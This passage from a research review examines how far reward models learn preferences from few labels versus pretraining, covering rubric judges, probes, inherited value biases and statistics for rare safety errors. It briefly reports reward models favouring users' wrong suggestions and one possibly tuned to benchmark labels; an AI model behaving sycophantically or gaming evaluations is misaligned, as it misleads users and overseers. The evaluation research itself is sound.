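| RewardBench 2, safety | 77.13 | 87.47 | +10.34 |

Qwen3-32B judged almost 95% of refusal cases correctly without any rubric. Adding the rubrics removed more than a third of its remaining errors on refusals and almost half of its safety errors on RewardBench 2. But none of the five rubric headings is about harm, and the pairs came from general conversations. The rubrics therefore most likely made the model compare answers more carefully, using knowledge of what is harmful that it already had.

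That is encouraging for familiar dangers, but it is no evidence that a model can learn a new one from 70 pairs. Xie and colleagues warn that rubrics from general chat may miss the details of specialised areas such as adversarial safety. They suggest inducing rubrics from pairs in the specialised area, which would still require labels for the rare cases.

### Linear heads on frozen models

Training only a linear head on a frozen base model shows more directly what the pretrained representation contains. The head can reweight features the base model already has but can't create new ones. If a head trained on a few labels reaches high accuracy on a critical preference, using test pairs that differ in style from the training pairs, the base model almost certainly already had the relevant feature.

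Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained such heads without human preference labels. They used Qwen3-VL, a family of models that process images and text, and trained each head to score a web caption above an altered copy. For example, "two brown horses beside a red fence" might become "two brown horses beside a blue fence". A simple program made 22,000 of these pairs in ten seconds. The head for the smallest model had only 2,048 parameters.

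The reward model built on the 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, a test of reward models for images and text, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. A frozen head trained on altered captions also scored three to five points higher than one trained on the same number of pairs from a curated preference dataset.

Li and colleagues used labels only to choose which layer of the network the head should read. They made this choice using a labelled benchmark, and it raised the score by 5.8 points over using the last layer. Perez and colleagues warned about hidden validation labels like these. The VL-RewardBench result is still a fair test because that benchmark wasn't used to choose the layer.

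The experiment also shows how much a zero-label baseline depends on how researchers query the model. When Li and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter model's own probabilities to pick the better response, it scored 54.2% on VL-RewardBench. The label-free head on the same model scored 68.2%. If a developer then trained on human preferences and reached 70%, the labels would seem to add almost 16 points over the first baseline but less than two over the second. Researchers should therefore measure the gain from labels against the best zero-label score they can find.

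The heads went most badly wrong on safety. On the safety and bias category of Multimodal RewardBench, the head on the smallest model scored 99.8%, although it was trained without safety labels. The same method scored 18.7% on the 8-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues traced the difference to response length, which correlated with the heads' scores in opposite directions in the two models. A developer who tested only the smaller model could have mistaken its accidental near-perfect score for an understanding of safety. The public version of the benchmark also leaves out its toxicity cases.

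Similar average scores can hide such differences. Li and colleagues trained two heads on separate parts of the altered captions. The heads scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the benchmark categories that length does not distort, but 72.0% and 78.4% on detecting statements that the image doesn't support.

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) froze each model and trained a linear classifier on its representations of about 12,000 labelled responses to tell harmful ones from harmless ones. Accuracy was 80.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 86.5% and 90.9% for two reward models built on the same family. Preference training seems to have made harm easier to detect from the representations, but much of the information was also present in the chat model. The paper says in one place that its baselines had also had preference training, so the comparison may understate what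 the labels added.

Preference training doesn't always help. UltraRM-13B, a reward model from the Llama 2 family, scored 54.5% on harmlessness, against 78.1% for Llama-2-13B-Chat. Its average over six qualities was slightly higher, at 74.4% against 73.5%. A small reward model built on Gemma also scored 54.5% on harmlessness, which suggests that the classifiers for both reward models gave every response the same label. Huo and colleagues trained each classifier for only one pass through the data, so the information may still have been present but harder to extract. Either way, training on a few more safety labels would have had much less usable information to draw on.

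### Few-shot judges

Other methods train the judge itself on a small dataset. Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *GFRIEND*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct using 3,000 preference pairs. They first trained the model to write out its reasoning, then had it judge each labelled pair several times. The label shows which judgements were correct. If two of five are correct, matching each of them with each of the three wrong ones gives six training examples.

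The method also measures how confidently the model wrote each judgement and sorts the judgements into four levels, from confidently right to confidently wrong. It gives more weight to training examples whose two judgements are further apart on this scale. Training then makes the correct judgements more likely.

The results illustrate why the zero-label baseline matters. All four tests have two options, so guessing scores 50%. The last column shows how much of the accuracy above 50% appeared only after training.

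| Test | Untrained judge | GFRIEND | Share gained in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 65.0% | 80.4% | 51% |
| UltraFeedback | 62.9% | 72.4% | 42% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 66.4% | 72.1% | 26% |
| Medical questions | 51.0% | 83.0% | 97% |

Zhao and colleagues trained on 3,000 medical pairs and tested on another 500. The result is the best evidence here that a few thousand labels can add a great deal in a specialist field. Llama may already have known the medicine and been unable to use that knowledge to judge answers. However, training it to write out its reasoning raised accuracy only to 51.6%, so an unfamiliar format can't explain the whole gain. But if the accepted and rejected answers came from different kinds of writer, the model could have learned to recognise the writer instead of the better advice.

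The safety gain is less clear. It was 5.7 points on PKU-SafeRLHF but 16.5 points on RewardBench's safety section (from 68.0% to 84.5%). A conventional reward model trained on the same 3,000 general pairs reached 44.2% on PKU-SafeRLHF, worse than guessing. This suggests a problem with that baseline, so GFRIEND's large lead over it is weak evidence of data efficiency.

GFRIEND's way of multiplying labels also depends on what the base model can already do. If all five judgements of a dangerous answer are wrong, there is no correct one to match them with, and the label produces no training examples. When the model has a 5% chance of judging a pair correctly, five attempts include at least one correct judgement only 23% of the time. The method therefore learns most from pairs the model judges inconsistently and least from those it consistently gets wrong, which may matter most for safety.

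Methods that adapt to individual users can borrow from other people's labels as well as from pretraining. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, needed only about ten answers from a new user. They first used labels from many users to learn a set of base reward functions φ, then treated each user's reward as a weighted sum:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_j \lambda_{ij}\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

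The ten answers only have to determine the weights λ for user i. In a test with real users, the personalised responses beat GPT-4o's default responses 67% of the time. But if none of the base functions distinguishes a safe response from a dangerous one, no weighted combination of them can either, however many questions the new user answers.

### Measuring how hard a preference is to learn

Subtracting a baseline shows how much accuracy rose after labelling, but not whether the representation made the preference easy to learn. Language-model researchers have developed several measures of ease of learning that use probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal features.

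A probe can be accurate because the features contain the answer or because the probe memorised it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, separate the two with a control task, which has the same inputs but random answers. In their part-of-speech experiments, they gave each word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability research, still presents it as a check on probe results.

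For a safety preference, the control needs something that recurs in both training and test pairs, such as a drug name. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a base model can distinguish safe drug doses from dangerous ones. In the real labels, the answer with the safe dose is always preferred. In the control labels, the preference is reversed for a randomly chosen half of the drugs. If the probe scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on the control, it could be memorising drug names, and its accuracy would be little evidence that it works for a drug it hadn't seen.

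*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unnatural, because their answers are random and fixed, and that a pure memoriser does best on them. Control tasks are especially unreliable when the probe is itself a pretrained model, as in GFRIEND. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a pretrained probe learned 74.5% of the random tags, which made it seem unselective even though another test showed the opposite.

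Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure effort as well as accuracy. Imagine sending a list of labels to someone who has the inputs and an identical untrained probe. The sender transmits a first block of labels, both sides train on it, and the trained probe's predictions then make the next block cheaper to send. With K possible labels and a first block of t₁ of them, the total number of bits is

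$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_i \log_2 p_i(\text{next block})$$

where p_i is the probability that the probe gives to the true labels of the next block after training on the first i blocks. The total is small if the probe learns quickly. On one layer of a language model, the probe got 97.5% of the real tags right and 91.9% of the random ones, a modest difference. The description lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits.

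For preference pairs, K is 2, so the first labels take one bit each to encode. Suppose a probe is trained on the same 1,000 labels about drug doses with each of two base models. With the first, the probe predicts at chance until it has seen 50 labels, and then gives every true label a probability of 90%, which takes 0.15 bits per label. With the second, this takes 500 labels. The final accuracy is the same, but the totals are 194 and 576 bits. The first base model probably already had a feature for dangerous doses, while the second needed much more training.

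Donoway and colleagues subtract the number of bits the fully trained model would need to encode the same number of new labels. The remainder, called excess description length, measures the useful information learned in training. In the example, it is 42 bits for the first model and 424 for the second. Random labels give about zero, because nothing learned from them helps with new cases.

The analysis also explains why very few labels are sometimes enough. If a model already treats 16 rules as equally plausible, four well-chosen labels can identify the right one, because each label halves the number of remaining rules. Teaching separate new facts takes more labels. If recognising a hazard requires learning 100 equally common facts, each from its own example, a developer labelling random relevant pairs would need about 519 labels on average. If only one pair in 2,000 is relevant, the developer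 would need to label about a million random pairs.

Rare preferences have little effect on any of these measures, or on average accuracy, when calculated on mixed data. Donoway and colleagues show that learning a rule that saves Δ bits per case on a share π of cases reduces the average description length by only πΔ bits, so researchers have to calculate description length on the critical pairs alone.

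The learning curves of different representations can also cross. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, compared three representations of handwritten digits by the loss of a probe:

| Representation | Loss with 60 examples | Loss with 31,936 examples | Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on other images | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
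| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |
| Compressed digits | 0.70 | 0.13 | More than 31,936 |

The compressed digits look best with 60 examples but are worst with the full dataset. A developer who used 60 labels about a rare danger to choose a base model could likewise pick the one that would do worst with more labels.

Whitney and colleagues instead fix the required loss in advance and measure how many labels are needed to reach it. They also measure the area between the loss curve and the required loss, which they call surplus description length. For a high-stakes preference, the required loss can reflect how much error is acceptable. Both measures can return a lower bound. With 60 examples, no representation reached the required loss, so the result for each was "more than 60". Such a bound is more useful than a ranking to someone deciding whether a reward model is ready to screen medical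 advice.

### When drawing out knowledge is enough

A developer who needs a reward model may not care where its accuracy came from. If Qwen3-8B can already predict most of what people prefer, drawing on that ability with 70 pairs takes far less than the 26 million pairs and 64 specialised processors behind Skywork's model. The rubrics are also easy to read and correct. The rubric-guided judge is slower, since its RewardBench 2 scores come from a majority vote over ten written judgements, but labels from scarce experts can easily cost more than the extra computing.

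*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes raising the probability of behaviour a model can already produce from extending what it can produce. Many safety preferences probably require only the first. Pretraining text contains many warnings against making bombs, so a capable model should need few labels to prefer a refusal over bomb-making instructions.

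The argument fails when developers use the same reduction in labels to predict how few a model will need to learn something else. The Llama results show that 70 pairs can add little when a judge starts from a low score. A newly discovered drug interaction may be missing from the pretraining data, and a company's new safety policy certainly is. A written rule can supply the policy without any labels, but the judge still needs enough knowledge to recognise the cases it covers. The base model may also have learned the wrong preference, since it inherits value biases from its training. A method that draws out those biases with few labels would make the reward model confidently wrong.

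To tell which of these situations they are in, a developer needs the zero-label score on the critical preference itself and a learning curve from labels on that preference. A high zero-label score on ordinary preferences isn't enough to distinguish between them.

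## Experiments that change the base model and keep the labels

Besides measuring a zero-label baseline, researchers can separate the effects of pretraining and labels by training reward models from different base models on the same labeled pairs. If the labels are enough to determine the answer to a question, the reward models should all give that answer, whichever base model they started from. If their answers still differ after training, either the labels weren't enough or training was too short or too constrained to learn the answer from them. Matching answers are harder to interpret, because the base models' answers may have matched before training on the labels.

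### "Love" and "Freedom"

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment of this kind. It builds on exhaustive token search, which much the same group introduced in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025). In this method, a reward model scores every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The earlier paper compared two reward models that the same developer built with the same preference data. The one based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the one based on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom".

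Christian and colleagues then wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. Scoring a whole vocabulary on all 54 would have required a lot of compute, so they scored only words from two dictionaries compiled by psychologists. One dictionary covers agency, meaning individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends"). They tested ten leading public reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama.

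When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. Familiarity alone does not explain this reversal, because a model that simply gave higher scores to familiar words would rank the same words higher in both cases.

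The averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the ranks follow normal distributions, a random result from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap heavily. The top ten tokens for the Gemma-based models included five communion words on average and no agency words. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words in their top ten, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33.

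The second dictionary covers five moral themes. In the rankings for the best thing, Llama-based models placed words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models placed words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. In the rankings for the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed, so the evidence on the other four themes is weaker.

### The same split before reward training

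The public reward models differ in size as well as base model. Three of the four Gemma-based ones have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the split in two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns. The split appeared in both the chat and the pretrained-only versions, so later tuning can't be its only source.

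They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward. As in DPO, the logarithm of the ratio of two models' probabilities gives the reward that would turn one model into the other. These ratios can be enormous for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so Christian and colleagues weighted them by the average probability:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

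Let p be Gemma's probability for a token and q be Llama's. If p is one in a trillion and q is one in a million, the log ratio is 13.8 but the score is 0.000007. If p is 10% and q is 30%, the log ratio is 1.1 and the score is 0.22. As a check, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten authority words, such as "obedience", and the measure recovered all ten.

For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest in the shared vocabulary, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size, so a larger base model may not remove it.

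### How many pairs it takes to narrow the gap

For the controlled test, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with identical settings. Each training run used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback collection, or about 77,000 from the first Skywork project. They saved each model every 1,000 training steps and repeated the token search.

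With the Skywork data, the gap narrowed over the first 4,000 steps and then stayed roughly constant. Each step used 16 pairs, so the gap levelled off before the models had gone through the data once. As it narrowed, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The labels therefore contained some information about these values, but not enough to make the models agree.

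The gap was smaller in runs with more data, and Christian and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate it. This threshold is approximate because only one of the dataset sizes was above 100,000, and the paper reports no repeats with different seeds to show how much the gap varies by chance.

Two other results suggest that 100,000 pairs won't always be enough. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B leaned even more strongly towards communion than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the Llama-based model didn't narrow during training on the Skywork data, and remained after training on 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. Christian and colleagues also found a large gap between Gemma- and Llama-based models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. But that group had used a regulariser, an extra term in the training loss, to preserve the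 base model's ability to generate text. This could also have preserved its values, so the result doesn't show that 630,000 pairs would be too few under ordinary training.

A simple model shows why using fewer labels could leave more of an inherited leaning in place. Suppose the leaning counts for as much as k labels on the subject, and a share π of the N training pairs is about that subject. The share of the original difference that remains is

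$$\frac{k}{k+\pi N}$$

If k is 100 and 1% of pairs are relevant, 9% of the difference remains after 100,000 pairs, 50% after 10,000 and 91% after 1,000. If only 0.05% are relevant, 67% remains after 100,000. A method that reaches the same average accuracy with a hundredth of the labels would keep much more of the base model's leaning, unless each label also taught it a hundred times as much about this subject. Christian and colleagues didn't test low-data methods, so the size of this effect is unknown. The formula also predicts that the difference will keep shrinking, which doesn't fit the Qwen result.

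### How far the result reaches

One-word answers are very different from the advice people ask chatbots for, so a reward model that ranks "Freedom" above "Love" might still score two careful answers about a family conflict correctly. The earlier token-search paper used an automated search to find high-scoring answers of several tokens, and these answers showed similar patterns, but this is only preliminary evidence about whole paragraphs.

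The controlled experiments also used small models and low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Updating every weight might remove more of the inherited difference. The experiments tracked only agency and communion, so other values might need more or fewer labels.

The closest independent evidence is about language models rather than reward models. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied how models balance honesty and kindness. In a typical question, a speaker privately rates a friend's cake at one star out of five, and the language model picks what the speaker would say from eight options. The researchers then fitted a model of human politeness to the choices:

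$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}$$

The three terms represent conveying the truth, making the listener feel good, and appearing to balance the two in a particular way. The weights ω measure how much each matters.

Murthy and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama chat models on two preference datasets, using either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did with either dataset and either algorithm, and the difference persisted. UltraFeedback also led to more weight on information than Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data did, as the researchers had expected.

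One measure did converge under PPO, where all four combinations of model and dataset projected a similar balance between honesty and kindness. Under DPO, Qwen projected a much more informational balance than Llama. Persistence is also less surprising in a language model than in a reward model, because a language model starts with the base model's behaviour and training normally penalises it for moving far from that behaviour. The study therefore supports the general pattern but doesn't replicate the reward-model result.

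### Similar scores, different judgements

A benchmark average can hide differences between base models. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models on one small dataset, with the best learning rate for each. It did this once with numerical ratings of qualities such as correctness, and once with preference labels for the same responses. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for the two base models that Christian and colleagues used.

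| Labels and base model | Overall | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, Gemma 2 2B | 78.0% | 79.9% | 80.7% |
| Ratings, Llama 3.2 3B | 77.7% | 87.7% | 59.3% |
| Preference labels, Gemma 2 2B | 69.9% | 67.6% | 81.3% |
| Preference labels, Llama 3.2 3B | 56.9% | 50.8% | 58.9% |

With ratings, the overall scores are almost equal, but the Llama-based model is nearly eight points better on safety and 21 points worse on reasoning. With preference labels, the Gemma-based model is far ahead on safety. The base model's effect on safety therefore depends on the kind of label and the training method.

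Some differences between base models remain even with very large datasets. Liu and colleagues trained the main Skywork-Reward-V2 models on the same 26 million pairs. According to *RewardBench 2*, the version built on Qwen3-8B almost matches the one built on Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics but scores 16 points lower on following precise instructions. It also makes nearly twice as many errors on safety, but the difference is only about 12 cases out of 450.

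The Llama-based model has the higher average on *RewardBench 2*, but it does worse on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each reward model could answer correctly. The Llama-based model then favoured the wrong answer 30.8% of the time, and the Qwen-based one 23.7%. Another developer's reward model, also built on Llama 3.1 8B but trained differently, did so 58.3% of the time. Changing the training made a much larger difference here than changing the base model.

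Even base models with the same design can produce different reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of Google's T5 that differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then trained five reward models from each copy on the same preference labels. On held-out pairs about summaries and helpfulness, the accuracies of the 25 reward models had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Yet when two reward models from different copies each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Comparing their accuracies would have revealed almost none of this disagreement, though some of it must be over near-ties that hardly matter.

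Category scores can also be misleading about values. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five public reward models on moral judgement, and they scored between 70.3% and 75.1%. The model that did best on standard benchmarks scored 97.7% on questions about virtue but 42.1% on questions about utilitarianism, worse than guessing. Changing the prompt to ask for a pleasant situation raised its accuracy on the standard utilitarian questions from 41.7% to 69.3%, so much of the apparent difference in values came from the wording. The models also differ in their training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the base model.

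### When inheritance helps

A developer may want the preferences that a reward model inherits from its base model. Ahrabian and colleagues used the same ratings to train one reward model from the purely pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B and another from its chat version. Safety accuracy was 64.7% for the first and 84.6% for the second. The difference came from Meta's earlier tuning of the chat model, so a developer with few safety labels would do much better to start from that version.

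Agency and communion are harder to judge, because neither is better in general. Suppose an elderly patient asks whether to refuse an operation that their children want them to have. One answer emphasises the patient's right to decide, and the other talking it through with the family. If the preference data contains almost no such cases, which answer the reward model scores higher may depend on whether the developer started from Llama or Gemma, and the developer may never have thought of choosing a base model as a decision about values.

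Developers can look for such cases by training two reward models on the same pairs, each from a different base model, and sending people the prompts on which the two disagree. This could reveal inherited leanings that all the heads in Asghari and colleagues' method share, but not errors that both base models learned in pretraining. Gemma and Qwen both lean towards communion, so comparing them would reveal less of that leaning than comparing either one with Llama.

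## How many test cases a claim about rare errors needs

To show that a reward model has learned a critical preference from few labels, researchers have to test it on held-out pairs about that preference. They may have only a few dozen such pairs, and the accuracy measured on so few can be far from the model's true accuracy.

### Error bars on small tests

If a reward model is right on a share p of n independent pairs, the standard error of its accuracy is

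$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 90% measured on 100 pairs has a standard error of 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 84% to 96%.

The formula fails when a model makes no mistakes, because it then gives a standard error of zero however small the test is. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small evaluations and found that intervals based on this formula are generally too narrow. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. For a model that gets 90 out of 100 pairs right, the Wilson interval runs from 82.6% to 94.5%.

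If a model makes no errors on a test, the rule of three is a simpler way to bound its error rate. A model with error rate e has a probability of (1 − e)^n of making no errors in n cases, and this drops below 5% once e exceeds about 3/n. No errors in 300 cases therefore gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Raising the confidence to 99% for the same bound takes about 460 cases without an error.

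Drug-safety analysts use this rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups of patients. If 300 safety cases cover ten hazards equally, each hazard has 30 cases, so even a perfect score can only put the upper bound on each hazard's error rate at about 10%.

A model with a true error rate below 1% can easily fail such a test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has a 78% chance of making at least one mistake in 300 cases. After one mistake, a developer needs about 470 cases in total to support the same 1% bound.

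Finding rare cases can be harder than labelling them. If they make up 2% of a natural sample, finding 300 of them requires searching about 15,000 comparisons. At 0.05%, OpenAI's figure for the share of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, it requires searching about 600,000.

These figures assume independent cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on a test with several questions about each passage of text, the correct standard error was three times the usual estimate. Such a test is only as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

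### When the test labels are wrong

Suppose a share e of the test labels is wrong, and the model's mistakes are unrelated to the labellers'. A model with true accuracy a then has a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 90% and a 99%-accurate one scores 89.2%. Reliably detecting this 0.8-point difference takes about 23,000 pairs per model if the two models are tested on different pairs. It takes only about 1,200 if both models judge the same pairs and the developer compares their results pair by pair, as Miller recommends, because most of the label noise then cancels out.

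When about 10% of the labels are wrong, the rule of three can't be applied directly, because a perfect model would disagree with about 30 of 300 labels. Experts could recheck those disagreements, but they would miss the cases where the model and the label are wrong in the same way. There may be many such cases if similar people labelled the training and test data. A model that reproduced every labelling mistake would score 100%, about ten points more than a perfect model.

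Land and Bikel (2026) found a possible example in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. They collected the answers of 114 models to seven benchmarks and flagged the items on which stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to reject the official answer. A language model reviewing the items classified 81% of the flagged labels as wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 matched 78% of the flagged labels on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it to them too closely. Land and Bikel couldn't check because the training data is not public.

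Estimates of how many labels are wrong vary widely. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of 8,552 test pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which language models re-examined the 450 most suspicious pairs. One model confirmed 191 errors, but at least two of the three models agreed on only 118, and all three agreed on only 38. Ahrabian and colleagues had doctoral students relabel 50 RewardBench pairs that the best reward models often got wrong, where bad labels should be most common. The students' majority vote matched the benchmark 98% of the time, but one mismatch in 50 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 9% among such pairs.

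Random mistakes do less damage in training data, as Shen and colleagues' experiment with reversed labels showed.

### How far people disagree about safety

Calling a label wrong assumes that there is a right answer, and people often disagree about what is safe. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people judged whether each of 1,050 exchanges was harmful. They agreed on 92.6%, but mainly because most of the exchanges were harmless. One person marked 161 as harmful and the other marked 103. Of the 171 exchanges that at least one of them marked as harmful, both marked 93. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.66.

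Annotators tend to agree less on harder cases. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for prompts that a strong safety classifier had misjudged. A test made up of cases that are difficult for models will therefore probably have less reliable labels. The same person can also rate equivalent prompts inconsistently. In data analysed for *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a person's harm ratings for two equivalent prompts differed by more than the paper's limit for reasonable variation in 16.7% of pairs.

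Expert raters disagree too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to mental-health prompts on eight five-point scales. The psychiatrists' reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect and below 0.40 counts as poor. They disagreed more about suicide and self-harm than about most other risks.

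Much of the disagreement came from consistent differences in standards. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 for clarity about the limits of AI, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Some of these differences would disappear in preference pairs, since a strict rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same response. But the psychiatrists also had different priorities. One cared most about avoiding harm and another about keeping the person engaged enough to seek help, which can lead them to prefer different responses.

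*Diverging Preferences* (2024) likewise found that disagreements about which response is better often reflect different perspectives. Collecting more labels then gives a more precise estimate of the split but doesn't resolve it. Developers can report accuracy against each expert separately, or test only on cases where the experts agree. Testing only on those cases gives cleaner labels but leaves out contested cases, which may include some of the most serious ones.

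### When some errors cost more

Even with perfect labels and plenty of test cases, the more accurate model can be the worse choice. This can happen, for example, when 2% of pairs are critical and an error on a critical pair is 1,000 times as serious as an error on any other.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on ordinary pairs | 5% | 8% |
| Error on critical pairs | 10% | 1% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.9% | 92.1% |
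| Expected cost per comparison | 2.05 | 0.28 |

Model A is more accurate, but its expected harm is about seven times Model B's. Model B remains better as long as a critical error does more than about 16 times as much harm as an ordinary one.

A typical random sample contains far too few critical pairs to reliably tell an error rate of 10% from one of 1%. In 1,000 random comparisons, about 20 are critical, and a model with a 10% error rate on critical pairs has a 12% chance of getting all of them right. Telling the two rates apart reliably takes about 100 critical pairs per model, or 5,000 random comparisons.

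### Finding enough rare cases

Stratified sampling greatly reduces the number of test cases needed. The developer samples critical and ordinary pairs separately, measures the error rate on each, and combines the two rates, weighting each by that type's natural share of pairs, here 2% and 98%. With 300 critical pairs and 700 ordinary ones instead of 20 and 980, the standard error of model A's critical error rate drops from 6.7 percentage points to 1.7, while that of its ordinary error rate rises only from 0.7 to 0.8.

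This works only if the developer can recognise critical cases before testing. Suppose a classifier picks them out but misses a fifth of them, perhaps because people described the danger indirectly. The 300 selected pairs then provide no information about the missed cases, where the reward model may also do worst. The developer could search a sample of what the classifier rejected, but only about one in 250 of those cases would be critical.

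Dangerous responses can also be rare even when dangerous questions are common. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a particular question by using importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sample k answers from this unsafe version, and correct for the change:

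$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here p and q are the probabilities that the original and unsafe models give to answer x, and h is 1 if a judge model classifies the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose a particular harmful answer has a probability of one in 10,000 in the original model and one in ten in the unsafe one. In 500 samples from the unsafe model, it appears about 50 times, each with a weight of 0.001, which gives the correct estimate of one in 10,000. If the 500 samples came from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none of them contained it.

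Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. Their method requires access to the model's weights, a reliable judge, and an unsafe version that can produce every kind of harmful answer the original can. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied importance sampling to rare inputs and also found it beat direct sampling. But Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest events, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero. They suggest that an audit for catastrophic risks may do better with a method that tends to overestimate their probability.

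Testing each prompt once can miss most of the prompts that can produce unsafe responses, even if it measures the average rate of unsafe responses correctly. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), 7.5% of a Qwen model's responses were unsafe whether researchers sampled 5 or 150 per prompt, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 771 with 5 samples to 1,554 with 150. A reward model always gives the same response the same score, but it can still judge the two responses in a test pair correctly and misjudge other responses to the same prompt.

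Developers can also write critical cases themselves. The safety section of *RewardBench* (2024) tests whether reward models prefer refusals of dangerous requests but not of harmless requests that contain similar words. Developers can write as many cases as their resources allow, but they have no natural frequencies by which to weight them. A perfect score on 300 written cases puts an upper bound on the error rate for cases written the same way, and that bound applies to real conversations only to the extent that the written cases resemble them.

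### Extrapolating to the worst case

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. For each query, they measure the probability p that the language model shows some harmful behaviour, which can be informative even when every sampled answer is safe. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a line to the ten highest scores:

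$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\psi + b$$

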